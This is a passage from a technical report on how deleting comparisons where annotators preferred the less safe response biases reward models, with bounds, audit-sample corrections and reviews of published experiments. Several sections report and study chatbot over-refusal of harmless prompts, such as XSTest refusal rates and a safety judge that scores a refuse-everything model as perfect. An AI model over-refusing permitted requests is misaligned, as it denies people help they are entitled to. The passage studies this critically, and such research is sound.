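The economist Charles Manski developed a way to use incomplete data without such assumptions. The analyst computes the answer for every value the missing outcomes could have had. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, used a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men and could find only 64 of them six months later, of whom 21 had a home. The share of the 106 men with a home must therefore have been between 21/106, or 20%, if all 42 missing men were still homeless, and 63/106, or 59%, if all of them had found homes.

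*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that such bounds are sharp, meaning that the data do not rule out any value inside them. An analyst could get a single figure by assuming that the missing men resembled the others, but the data could never refute that assumption. Interviewing more men would narrow the range only if the interviewers lost track of a smaller share of them.

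Truncated comparisons are harder, because the analyst doesn't know which group each missing record belongs to. Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed that bounds are still possible when outcomes and characteristics are missing together. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the formula. For group x, the known outcomes count for a share

r(x) = (share of all records that are complete and in group x) / (that share + share of all records that are missing),

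and the remaining 1 − r(x) could be anything. The denominator supposes that every missing record came from group x.

In the two-group example, the analyst knows that the filter deleted 1,150 comparisons but not how they split between the groups. The safe response's win rate in Group A could be as low as 731/1,881, or 0.389, if all the deleted comparisons came from that group, and as high as 1 if none did. The same calculation for Group B gives bounds of 119/1,269, or 0.094, and 1. The true win rates, 0.731 and 0.119, lie within these bounds.

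These ranges are wide, but the two groups cannot both be at the bottom of their ranges, since each deletion belongs to only one of them. The analyst also knows that the annotator preferred the unsafe response in every deleted comparison, which is more than Manski assumes about the missing men. Together these facts give

731 / p(A) + 119 / p(B) = 2,000,

where p(A) and p(B) are the shares that preferred the safe response in each group. A mild assumption about one group now limits the other. If the curator is confident that at least half the annotators preferred the safe answer in Group A, at most 731 of the deletions came from there. At least 419 then came from Group B, where the safe answer can have won no more than 22% of comparisons. The curator has established that most people in Group B preferred the unsafe answer, using three counts (the kept comparisons in each group and the total number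 of deletions) and an assumption that few would dispute.

Stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The linear model gave exact figures for both groups. The assumption about Group A gives only an upper bound for Group B, but that bound doesn't depend on how people weigh usefulness.

The bounds are tighter when the filter deletes few pairs. At the 6.9% rate estimated from the clinicians' scores, a curator who kept 1,000 mixed pairs would have deleted about 74. If 800 of the kept pairs concern clearly dangerous requests, the safe response won at least 800/874, or 92%, of those comparisons, because at most 74 were deleted. For a rare topic with 20 kept pairs, the lower bound is 20/94, or 21%. So even when the overall deletion rate is low, the safe response could have lost most comparisons on a rare topic.

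Deletion counts for each group remove the remaining uncertainty about the averages. With 269 deletions in Group A and 881 in Group B, the shares favouring the safer response are 731/1,000 and 119/1,000. These counts also make it possible to test the linear model. They imply gaps of 1 and −2, and the difference of 3 matches the one predicted from the matched pairs. If annotators had ignored usefulness in mixed pairs, the deletions would have split 989 to 161. If curators published deletion counts by topic, outsiders could check whether preferences carry over from matched to mixed pairs.

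Such counts identify only the average for each category. If the safe response won 70% of comparisons about medicine, it may have won 70% on every question, or 95% on half of them and 45% on the rest. Finer categories help until each has too few comparisons to give a reliable share. Learning more than these averages requires records that the script usually throws away, such as the text of the deleted pairs or an audit sample of them.

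### Allowing for annotator error

The deletion rate reflects the choices annotators made, including any mistakes. A curator who wants to know what they would have chosen without mistakes needs the error rate, which cannot be determined from the comparisons. The curator can instead try several plausible error rates and see how much the answer changes. This is called a *sensitivity analysis*, and Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues recommend it for preference data that violate the usual assumptions. The calculation below is original.

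Let t be the share of mixed pairs in which an annotator who made no mistakes would prefer the safe response. Suppose every annotator marks the wrong response with probability ρ, which is below one half and is the same in both directions. The safe response then wins a recorded share

1 − q = t(1 − ρ) + (1 − t)ρ.

Solving for t gives

t = (1 − q − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ).

For a deletion rate of 20%, the results are:

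| Error rate ρ | Error-free share preferring the safe response | Mistakes among 200 deletions per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.833 | 42 |
| 0.10 | 0.875 | 88 |
| 0.20 | 1.000 | 200 |

In the last row, every deleted comparison was a mistake, so the filtered data correctly imply that people always prefer the safe response. In the third row, 112 of the 200 deleted comparisons reflected genuine preferences, and the filter also keeps about 12 comparisons in which someone who preferred the unsafe response marked the safe one by mistake.

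The formula also implies that, under these assumptions, the error rate cannot exceed the deletion rate. Even if everyone really preferred the safe response, errors alone would delete a share ρ of the pairs. With q = 0.2, for example, an error rate of 0.3 would require t to be above one, which is impossible. Similarly, a curator whose filter removes 7% of mixed pairs cannot justify it by claiming that annotators err 20% of the time.

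The same defence fails in Group B, where the filter deleted 88.1% of comparisons. With no errors, t is 0.119. It falls to 0.077 at an error rate of 5% and to zero at 11.9%. Symmetric random errors at any rate below one half pull the recorded share towards one half, so correcting for them can only enlarge the recorded majority for the unsafe response.

Annotators can miss a flaw in a long, confident answer, so they may wrongly choose such an answer more often than they wrongly choose a short referral. If errors happen only in that direction, and a share e of those who would prefer the safe response after careful thought mark the unsafe one, then the share who would prefer the safe response after careful thought is t = (1 − q)/(1 − e). For the borderline medical questions, where 70% of votes favoured the safe response, an error rate of 18% would raise t to 85%. For every annotator in Group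 B to have really preferred the safe response, 88% of them would have had to mark the unsafe one by mistake.

Annotators can disagree without either being mistaken. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that standard practice treats disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* separates mistakes from real ambiguity, and gives the example of a cautious answer that people may want in a safety-critical setting but dislike in casual conversation. A curator who sets ρ from the annotators' disagreement rate would count such differences as mistakes and make the filter look more accurate than it is. The relevant rate is how often annotators would withdraw their own choice after a second, careful look.

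## Corrections that use extra records or new labels

How much a curator can recover depends on which records exist besides the filtered comparisons. If the deleted votes were kept, the curator can restore them without any statistical correction. A random sample of the deleted votes, the unlabelled text of the original pairs, or ratings of how strongly annotators preferred the winner can each replace part of what the filter removed, but each requires more assumptions. If none of these records exists, someone has to collect new votes.

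### Restoring deleted comparisons

A filtering script usually reads one file and writes another, so the original file with all the votes may still exist. Training on the original needs no correction. In the two-group example, the safe answer is as useful as the unsafe one in Group A and much less useful in Group B. With all the votes included, the safe answer wins 73.1% of the 1,000 mixed pairs in Group A and 11.9% of the 1,000 in Group B, and the best-fitting gaps are the true ones, 1 and −2.

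A list of the pairs sent to annotators can be enough even without the votes, because a mixed pair missing from the filtered file must be a reversed comparison. As with blanked votes, this works only if the curator also knows why each pair was removed.

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) built a labelling pipeline that keeps such records and labels pairs by written rules instead of people's votes. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, fills in ten attributes, such as the topic of the prompt, whether the prompt asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight rules turn these attributes into one of five verdicts on each response, ranked from "helpful compliance" (highest) to "harmful compliance" (lowest), and the response with the higher verdict wins. The pipeline stores the attributes, the rules that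 applied and the verdicts. It labelled 465 of 481 candidate pairs and excluded the other 16, 11 because the two verdicts had equal rank and 5 because no rule covered one of the responses. Lyu and Rahmani recomputed everything from the stored records, without calling the language model again, and got the same 465 labels and 16 exclusions.

A similar log would make the one-sided filter reversible, but it would not correct wrong labels. Lyu and Rahmani compared the language model's prompt attributes with the most common judgement of six people on 200 prompts. The model agreed with the people on whether a prompt asks for an explicit procedure in 76% of the scorable cases. In all 43 disagreements, it recorded a request for steps where most of the people saw none. The rules treat a substantive answer to such a request on a sensitive topic as harmful, so this error can make a good answer lose its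 comparison. The model also failed to return usable attributes for 8 of the 22 prompts that were harmful and about self-harm, though it did so for every other prompt, so a pipeline that silently dropped failures would have lost more than a third of that category.

The labelling procedure also affected the trained chatbot. In an earlier version, the language model assigned the prompt's attributes separately for each response, and it often gave the same prompt different attributes. Assigning them once per prompt reversed 65 of the 465 labels. Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B-it on both sets of labels with direct preference optimisation. The model trained on the shared-attribute labels refused 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 3.0 percentage points less than the model trained on the earlier labels. On 655 toxic prompts, the difference was 0.2 points, too small to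 distinguish from chance.

### Keeping a random sample of reversed comparisons

A curator who wants most reversed comparisons out of the training data can keep a random fraction π of them, an *audit sample*, and delete the rest. In mixed pairs of kind z, safe wins then survive in proportion to p(z), and reversed comparisons in proportion to π(1 − p(z)). The odds of a safe win among the survivors are

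p(z) / (π(1 − p(z))),

which is 1/π times the true odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds in the surviving data are therefore

Δ(z) + log(1/π).

At π = 0.1 the shift is 2.30 for every kind of mixed pair.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe wins kept | 731 | 119 |
| Reversed comparisons kept | 27 | 88 |
| Safe wins among the survivors | 96.4% | 57.5% |
| Log-odds among the survivors | 3.30 | 0.30 |
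| Log-odds after subtracting 2.30 | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| Standard error | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Standard error with all 1,000 votes | 0.07 | 0.10 |

*Bayesian Modeling and MCMC Computation in Linear Logistic Regression for Presence-only Data* (Divino, Golini and colleagues, 2013) gives the general rule. If records with one outcome enter the sample with probability ρ₁ and records with the other outcome with probability ρ₀, the log-odds shift by log(ρ₁/ρ₀). Here ρ₁ is 1 and ρ₀ is π. The rule requires all records with the same outcome to have the same chance of inclusion. If a member of staff removes the most alarming answers from the audit sample, π is zero for those answers, and the correction fails where the curator most needs it.

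This is the same intercept shift as in case-control studies, a result for which Imbens and Lancaster (1993), in *Case-Control Studies with Contaminated Controls*, cite Prentice and Pyke (1979). An epidemiologist who doesn't know what fraction of all healthy people entered the study cannot correct the intercept, but a curator can, because the curator chooses π.

There are two ways to make the correction. The first adds log(1/π) to the reward gap inside the loss, for mixed pairs only and during training only. The loss is then

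−log σ(Δ + log(1/π)) for a safe win, and
−log σ(−Δ − log(1/π)) for a reversed comparison.

This constant, called an *offset*, accounts for the surplus of safe wins, so the network learns the true Δ. The other method, inverse-probability weighting, works here because some reversed comparisons survive. It leaves the gap unchanged and multiplies the loss of each audited comparison by 1/π, so at π = 0.1 each one counts ten times.

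Both methods give the same answer when each group has its own gap, but they differ once groups share parameters. Suppose the matched pairs have fixed the usefulness weight at 1, leaving only the safety weight b to estimate. The standard error of b is 0.06 with all 2,000 votes, 0.11 with the audit sample and an offset, and 0.14 with the audit sample and weights. Weighting is less precise because a few heavily weighted comparisons dominate the estimate. With weighting, one careless vote for bomb instructions can also affect the network ten times as much as an ordinary vote, while with the offset its effect never exceeds that of one vote.

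Weighting has the advantage that it needs no logistic model. Imbens and Lancaster credit the general method to Manski and Lerman (1977). If people's choices contain cycles, or the network cannot represent them for some other reason, the weighted fit still tends towards the compromise that the complete data would have produced, while the fit with an offset tends towards a different one. Weighting is probably better for a curator with many audited comparisons, and the offset for one with few.

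Leaving out the correction is worse than either. The gap is then finite but 2.30 too large, and the reward model wrongly ranks the safe response first whenever the true share favouring it is between 9% and 50%, as it would in Group B. If a chatbot is trained on these scores with a KL coefficient of β, the optimal chatbot's odds of giving the safe answer are too high by a factor of (1/π)^(1/β). This factor is 10 at β = 1 and ten billion at β = 0.1.

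Sampling reversed comparisons loses more precision when they are rarer. In Group B, where most votes went against the safe answer, a tenth of them is plenty. At the 6.9% deletion rate estimated from the clinicians' scores, a curator who keeps 1,000 safe wins would audit only about 7 reversed comparisons at π = 0.1, and the standard error of the overall log-odds would be 0.37. A topic with ten reversed comparisons has a 35% chance of contributing none to the audit sample, and then its gap again has no finite best value. Keeping every reversed comparison in rare topics and one in ten elsewhere avoids this. The file then needs to record the π used for each row, because the offset or weight has to match it.

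An audit sample can also show whether the filter was removing mistakes. In the earlier example of 10,000 clearly dangerous pairs, 394 comparisons favoured the unsafe response, and 297 of those were slips. An audit at π = 0.1 would contain about 39 of the 394. If annotators reviewed these, they would withdraw about three quarters of their choices, give or take 7 percentage points. For the borderline pairs, the audit would contain about 312 of the 3,120 reversed comparisons, and annotators would withdraw roughly 7% of their choices. These results would be enough to justify deleting such comparisons for clearly dangerous pairs and to stop deleting them for borderline ones.

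### Unlabelled pairs from before the filter

Sometimes the curator has pairs like the original ones but cannot match them to the filtered file. A random sample of the annotation queue may have survived without identifiers, or the curator may be able to regenerate pairs by running the old prompts through the same language models. The safer response won every filtered comparison, and the outcomes of these other pairs are unknown, so the two samples together form *positive-unlabelled data*.

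The unlabelled sample supplies the missing distribution. As before, let f(z) be the share of kind z among mixed pairs before filtering and k(z) its share afterwards. Since k(z) = f(z) × p(z) / (1 − q), we have

p(z) = (1 − q) × k(z) / f(z).

In the two-group example, k is 0.86 in Group A and 0.14 in Group B, and f is 0.5 in both. The ratios k/f are 1.72 and 0.28, so the safe answer is about 6.1 times as likely to win in Group A as in Group B. The deletion rate, q, is 0.575. Multiplying each ratio by 1 − q, or 0.425, gives the probability that the safe answer wins, which is 0.731 in Group A and 0.119 in Group B.

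Even without the deletion rate, the analyst can bound the scale, because no probability can exceed one. Since p is at most 1 in Group A, 1 − q is at most 0.58. The filter must therefore have deleted at least 42% of the mixed pairs, and the safe answer won at most 16% of comparisons in Group B. The filtered comparisons alone were consistent with any scale above zero.

Texts don't divide neatly into two groups, so in practice the analyst would train a classifier to distinguish filtered pairs from unlabelled ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, its odds for a pair estimate k(z)/f(z). It would be a mistake to use the classifier's output directly as a preference probability, because that output would be 63% in Group A and 22% in Group B. Imbens and Lancaster make the same point about fitting an ordinary logistic regression to such data, since the probability that a record came from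 the positive sample isn't logistic even if preferences are.

*PUlasso* (Song and Raskutti, 2018) describes a correct fitting procedure, which builds on work in ecology by Ward and colleagues (2009). The procedure alternates between two steps. The first uses the current model to give each unlabelled record a probability of being positive. The second fits a logistic regression with an offset to all the records, using those probabilities as labels for the unlabelled ones. Suppose an analyst pools the 850 filtered comparisons with unlabelled copies of all 2,000 original pairs. Every safe win then appears twice, once with its label and once without, so the odds of a safe win are double the true odds and the offset is log 2, or about 0.69. In Group A, the pool contains 1,462 safe wins and 269 reversed comparisons at the true values. The log-odds are 1.69, and subtracting the offset gives the correct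 gap of 1.

Song and Raskutti assume that the overall share of positives is known. In their application, a search for working variants of an enzyme, a separate experiment measured this share precisely. A curator could use the number of deleted comparisons to work it out.

### Why a logistic curve is a poor substitute for the deletion rate

In principle, the shape of the logistic curve can determine the scale. If the usefulness weight is 1, as the matched pairs indicate, a ratio of 6.1 between the win rates in Groups A and B fits only b = 1. But the ratio barely changes with b when the safe response rarely wins.

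| Safety weight b | Win rate in Group A | Win rate in Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 11.9% | 6.1 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 0.7% | 17.8 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.09% | 19.7 |
| −6 | 0.25% | 0.01% | 20.0 |

Between b = −4 and b = −6, the share of mixed pairs that survive falls sevenfold, but the ratio changes by less than 2%. This is because a logistic curve is almost exponential at low probabilities, so lowering b divides every win rate by nearly the same number, just as a change in the unknown scale would. Only pairs that the safe response wins often, where the curve flattens, can distinguish a lower b from a change in scale. If the usefulness weight is also unknown, two groups are not enough even in theory, since one ratio cannot determine two weights.

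Imbens and Lancaster used simulations to measure how much it helps to know the overall share of positives, in a working paper later published as Lancaster and Imbens (1996). They generated 200 datasets for each of three designs, each dataset with 400 records and two explanatory variables. The estimator always converged when it used the true share. Without the share, it failed to converge in 11, 2 and 19 of the 200 datasets for the three designs. In the first design, the standard deviation of the intercept, which corresponds to b, was 0.98 across datasets without the share and 0.10 with it. The other coefficients were affected much less; for one of them, the standard deviation was 0.48 without the share and 0.29 with it. According to Divino and colleagues, Ward and colleagues had the same difficulty because estimates of the intercept and the overall share are correlated. For a curator, recording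 the number of deletions is therefore more useful than adding a great deal of text.

### When regenerated pairs differ from the originals

The formula for p(z) divides by f(z), so an error in f(z) makes p(z) wrong too. Suppose the regenerated pairs contain 60% from Group A and 40% from Group B, where the original split was even. With the correct deletion rate, the estimated win rates are 61% for Group A and 15% for Group B, instead of 73% and 12%. They still average to 42.5% over the regenerated pairs, so the deletion rate can't be used to detect the error. A large enough error in the other direction is detectable because it produces an impossible win rate. For example, if only 30% of the regenerated pairs are from Group A, its estimated win rate is 122%.

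New versions of the language models could easily cause such a shift, because a model with more safety training produces fewer unsafe answers and therefore fewer mixed pairs on some topics. Safety labels can cause it too. If a classifier misses a third of the unsafe answers in Group B, a third of that group's mixed pairs look matched, and an even mix becomes 60 to 40 even if both samples contain the same texts. A stricter classifier adds mixed pairs on borderline topics by including pairs that the original labels counted as matched. This makes the safe response look less popular on those topics, although nobody's preferences changed. Relabelling both samples with one classifier helps only partly, because the filter acted on the old labels.

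Liu, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Positive and Unlabeled Data*, study the general problem, in which the known positives and the positives hidden in the unlabelled sample have different distributions. One of their examples is a prostate cancer study in which 20% to 40% of the supposedly healthy group had undiagnosed cancer, probably with milder symptoms than the diagnosed patients. They show that the data cannot determine the share of positives without further assumptions, because any share smaller than the true one fits equally well if the analyst counts the remaining positives as negatives.

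Liu and colleagues assume that the distributions of hidden positives and of negatives each differ from that of the known positives by a factor of the form exp(α + xβ), where x describes the record. This makes the model identifiable up to swapping the labels of the positives and negatives. They suggest using outside knowledge to decide which is which, for example that positives are a minority. In mixed pairs, this would mean assuming in advance whether most annotators prefer the safe response, which is close to assuming the answer. They also derive a test of whether the two sets of positives have the same distribution. A curator could apply it to regenerated pairs, but its result depends on the same exponential form.

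### ImplicitRM and one-sided feedback from users

The closest published method for reward models is *ImplicitRM*, which Wang and colleagues designed for records of users copying a chatbot's answers, where not copying an answer does not prove dislike. They sort the records into four groups, according to whether the user liked the response and whether the user would act on a preference in that situation. Only the "positive and active" group produces a copy, so the other three look identical in the logs.

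Two small networks on top of a frozen language model estimate the chance that the user liked a response and the chance that the user would copy a response they liked. Suppose these are 60% and 50% for an uncopied response. The chance that the user would not copy it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, and the chance that the user liked it but did not copy it is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), or 30%. The probability that the user liked this uncopied response is therefore 30/70, or about 43%. Training treats the record as 43% positive and 57% negative, updates both networks and then recomputes the probabilities.

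Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but that condition is hard to meet. The copy rate determines only the product of the chance of liking and the chance of acting. A copy rate of 30% fits chances of 60% and 50%, but it fits 30% and 100% equally well, so separating the two requires other information.

To test the method, the researchers simulated one-sided feedback on three datasets with known ratings. They split the ratings into good and bad at the median, hid the labels of all bad responses and of some good ones, and left the test sets intact. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the rating was the severity of harm. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain.

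| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: treat every unlabelled response as bad | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM without the "positive and passive" group | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.685 |
| ImplicitRM with a fixed chance of acting | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| Full ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The method improves greatly on the naive one, and both of its parts contribute. Its lead over the best competitor is much smaller, at 0.03 to 0.05. The simulation leaves out much of what motivated the work. Wang and colleagues argue that people copy factual answers far more often than casual conversation, but in their simulation the chance of an action such as copying depends only on whether the response is good, not on its topic.

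They then used the reward models to train chatbots on PKU-SafeRLHF. On HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts, Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B had a safety score of 0.926 when trained with ImplicitRM and 0.838 with the naive method. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, counted every refusal as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored 1. The researchers did not report how often the chatbots refused harmless requests.

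ImplicitRM does not solve the truncation problem, because it scores single responses instead of comparing two and needs the unlabelled records, which the one-sided filter usually destroys. Where those records survive, the problem is easier than the one Wang and colleagues address. Every mixed pair in which the safer response won keeps its label, so an unlabelled mixed pair from the same file must be one in which the less safe response won. The naive rule of treating unlabelled records as negatives, which did much worse than ImplicitRM in their tests, would then be correct for these pairs.

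### Ratings of preference strength

Even if the unlabelled pairs are gone, the kept comparisons may include ratings of how strongly annotators preferred the winner, such as Meta's four levels. As the previous section suggested, a low share of strong preferences among the safe wins is a sign of many deletions. A *truncated ordered model* can use these ratings to estimate how many comparisons were deleted. The following calculations are original to this report.

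With the same logistic noise as before, and a threshold c above which annotators call a preference strong, the share of strong preferences among the kept safe wins is

s = σ(Δ − c) / σ(Δ).

Dividing by σ(Δ) accounts for the missing reversed comparisons. With c = 1, the share is 68% in Group A and 40% in Group B. Solving for the gap gives

exp(−Δ) = (1 − s) / (s × exp(c) − 1),

and the two shares lead back to gaps of 1 and −2. To train a network this way, a developer would replace the usual loss for kept mixed pairs with −log s for a strong preference and −log(1 − s) for a weak one. The weak preferences stop the gap from growing without limit.

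The threshold c can be estimated from matched pairs, because the filter keeps their votes in both directions. For example, when one response in a matched pair leads by 1, annotators prefer it strongly in 50.0% of cases and weakly in 23.1%, and they prefer the other response weakly in 15.0% and strongly in 11.9%. The better response's total win rate of 73.1% implies that the gap Δ is 1. Its strong win rate of 50.0% implies that Δ − c is 0, so c is also 1.

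The estimate's precision depends heavily on the gap. In Group A, with 731 safe wins, the sampling error in s is about 1.7 percentage points, which puts the gap between roughly 0.9 and 1.1. In Group B, with only 119 safe wins, the error is 4.5 points. A value of s one standard error above 40% implies a gap of −1.0, but a value one standard error below implies no finite gap, because s cannot fall below exp(−1), or 36.8%. Distinguishing a gap of −2 from one of −6 by two standard errors would take about 1,100 surviving safe wins. At a gap of −6, annotators would have to judge well over 400,000 pairs to produce that many.

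The signal fades because the upper tail of the logistic distribution is almost exponential, and an exponential tail has the same shape wherever it is cut. When the safe response is very unpopular, the few annotators who choose it have about the same mixture of strong and weak preferences whether the gap is −5 or −10. This result depends on assuming logistic noise, under which no gap fits an observed share of strong preferences of 36%. With normal noise of the same spread, the share would keep falling, and 36% would indicate a gap of about −2. A dataset with several levels of preference strength allows a partial check of the noise assumption, since each threshold gives its own estimate of the gap and the estimates should agree.

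The assumption most likely to fail is that "strong" means the same in mixed and matched pairs. Annotators working under safety guidelines might call every choice of a safe answer over an unsafe one "significantly better", regardless of how useful they found the answers. The model would then estimate very large gaps and few deletions, and the correction would reinforce the original bias.

### Collecting new votes

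When no useful records survive, a curator can collect new votes on mixed pairs, and may not need many. In the linear model, once the matched pairs have fixed the usefulness weight, only b is unknown. A hundred new votes on Group A pairs, recorded whichever response wins, estimate b with a standard error of 0.23. The same number of votes on pairs with a gap of −6 would give a standard error of 2.0, because nearly all of them would go the same way. New votes are therefore most informative where the outcome is hard to predict. A curator who collects them on only one topic still has to assume that b is the same on the others. New votes can also fix the scale for positive-unlabelled data. Two hundred votes on a random sample of regenerated mixed pairs would estimate the share of safe wins at 42.5%, with a standard error of 3.5 points.

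Adding the new votes to the filtered file does not remove the bias. If a curator adds 100 unfiltered votes in each group to the 731 and 119 old safe wins, the best-fitting gaps are 3.4 in Group A and 0.4 in Group B, so the ranking in Group B is still wrong. The new votes behave like an audit sample. If annotators originally judged n pairs of a given kind and the curator adds m new votes on that kind, the log-odds are too high by log(1 + n/m), which is 2.40 here. A curator who knows n can subtract this as an offset, but one who doesn't should estimate the gaps in mixed pairs from the new votes alone.

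The new annotators may also differ from the old ones or work under different instructions. The curator can check for this by including some matched pairs in the new batch, because the dataset still has the old votes on those pairs, whichever response they favoured. If the two panels disagree about these pairs, the new votes on mixed pairs are a poor guide to what the original annotators preferred.

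## Experiments that delete, flip or separate safety judgements

A direct test of the one-sided filter would train two otherwise identical reward models, one with the comparisons favouring the less safe response and one without, and compare their scores on unfiltered mixed pairs. None of the experiments below does this. Some delete a different set of pairs, some flip the unwanted votes instead of deleting them, and most train chatbots, whose behaviour reflects changes in the reward only indirectly. They can still test parts of the argument, such as whether a chatbot starts refusing harmless requests when it is trained on pairs in which the safe response always wins.

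### Removing the pairs with the least safe winners

In the closest experiment, *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then removed between 2% and 10% of the pairs, those in which the preferred response looked least safe compared with the rejected one, and trained new models on the rest. They scored the pairs using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. GPT-4o picked out 32 features that clearly concerned safety, and each pair's score was based on the activity of those features. As a control, the researchers removed equal numbers of pairs at random.

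They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is agreed to be better. The figures below are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the five removal rates.

| Reward model | Safety: nothing removed | Safety: random removal | Safety: targeted removal | Chat: random removal | Chat: targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
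| 1 billion parameters | 92.3 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| 3 billion parameters | 94.9 | 94.5 | 95.8 | 90.4 | 91.1 |

Targeted removal gave higher safety scores than random removal at every removal rate, but the average gain was little more than one point, and chat scores hardly changed. The gain may be less certain than it looks, because Shi and colleagues report two different safety scores, 95.95 and 94.83, for the larger model with 8% of pairs removed, and the discrepancy is nearly as large as the gain. Safety scores peaked when they removed 4% of the pairs. They suggest that removing more discards rare borderline cases, but they did not test this.

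Unlike the one-sided filter, the experiment used a learned score to choose which pairs to delete, so it probably deleted matched pairs and missed some reversed comparisons. The result is also limited because the benchmark prescribes a winner for each safety pair and so measures agreement with a policy. A reward model could greatly overstate how many people prefer a cautious answer about sleeping pills without losing points.

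### What the PiKacHHU filter removed

Kumar and colleagues deleted far more data. They had GPT-4o-mini label every response as safe or unsafe in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They kept a pair only if the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe, which left 10,931 of the original 92,840 pairs in their dataset, PiKacHHU.

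They also reported that the judge called 82.2% of winners unsafe and 2.1% of losers safe in PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 6.6% and 87.2% in HH-RLHF. A reversed comparison has both an unsafe winner and a safe loser, so adding the two shares for a dataset counts it twice. Subtracting the share of pairs actually deleted from that sum therefore gives the share of reversed comparisons.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
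|---|---|---|
| Safe winner, unsafe loser (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe winner, safe loser (reversed) | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Reversed, as a share of mixed pairs | 2% | 19% |

The last row estimates the deletion rate q that a one-sided filter would have had on each dataset. The two rates differ by a factor of nine, probably because the winner in PKU-SafeRLHF is the response annotators ranked as safer, while many of the votes in HH-RLHF went to the more helpful response. Only about 1,050 of the 81,909 deleted pairs were reversed comparisons. Nearly all the rest were matched pairs, which the one-sided filter would have kept.

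These figures depend on one automated judge. Kumar and colleagues compared it with human labels on 200 chatbot responses and found 93% agreement. Of the 100 responses the judge labelled safe, the human annotators considered 13 unsafe. If the same error rate held in the training data, about an eighth of PiKacHHU's "safe" winners would be unsafe.

### Over-refusal after one-sided training

Training on PiKacHHU should be a strong test of the idea that one-sided data cause over-refusal. The safe response wins every pair, and there are no matched pairs in which answering a harmless request beats refusing it. Kumar and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train three chatbots whose refusal behaviour other developers had removed. They compared ordinary training with a method they call Staged-Competence, which presents easy pairs first and updates the reference model between stages.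 The harmful-response rates below are averages over three sets of dangerous requests. Over-refusal is the share of prompts refused on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

| Chatbot | Harmful responses before training | Harmful responses, ordinary training | Harmful responses, staged training | Over-refusal, ordinary training | Over-refusal, staged training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
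| LLaMA-3-8B | 92.2% | 22.2% | 13.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7% | 38.1% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 73.9% | 10.3% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The near-zero over-refusal counts against the simple prediction that such data make a chatbot refuse everything that looks risky. It also counts against the earlier linear model, in which a reward model trained on data in which refusals never lose gives them a bonus on harmless requests too. Pretraining apparently lets a chatbot distinguish many harmless requests from harmful ones. Starting with models stripped of their refusals may also have kept over-refusal low, since these models would have had to change more before they refused too much.

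The experiment cannot isolate the filter's effect, because every trained chatbot learned from the filtered data. For LLaMA-3-8B, the fall in the rate of harmful responses from 92.2% to 22.2% measures the effect of training, and the further fall to 13.9% measures the combined effect of presenting easy pairs first and updating the reference model. A fixed order from easy to hard, without the updates, brought the rate to 16.5%. After ordinary training, 42.3% of responses to requests for unqualified professional advice were still harmful, compared with 16.5% across the categories well represented in the training data. Such requests, which could include the sleeping-pill question, made up only 1.3% of the training prompts. Filtering may have made them scarcer, but they may have been just as rare in the source datasets.

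Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, got a different result with far fewer one-sided pairs. They collected 3,808 questions to which the chatbot Zephyr-7B-beta had given unsafe answers, and instructed GPT-3.5-turbo to write safe, helpful answers to them. They added the new pairs, in which GPT-3.5's answer was always preferred, to the roughly 62,000 that Zephyr's developers had used, and repeated the training. The new chatbot scored much better on safety, but it refused 16.0% of the 250 safe XSTest prompts, up from 2.8%.

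Zhang and colleagues regard 16.0% as acceptable, since GPT-4 refused 13.2% and Llama-2-70B-Chat 26.8%. Still, the added pairs increased refusals almost sixfold while making up less than 6% of the training data. It is unclear why this happened here and not with PiKacHHU. Perhaps GPT-3.5 often refused these questions, whereas the safe winners in PiKacHHU are more varied. That would fit the earlier argument that over-refusal depends on how often the safe response is a refusal, but nobody has compared the two sets of winners. The difference could also come from the starting chatbots, which were not the same.

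### When matched pairs help

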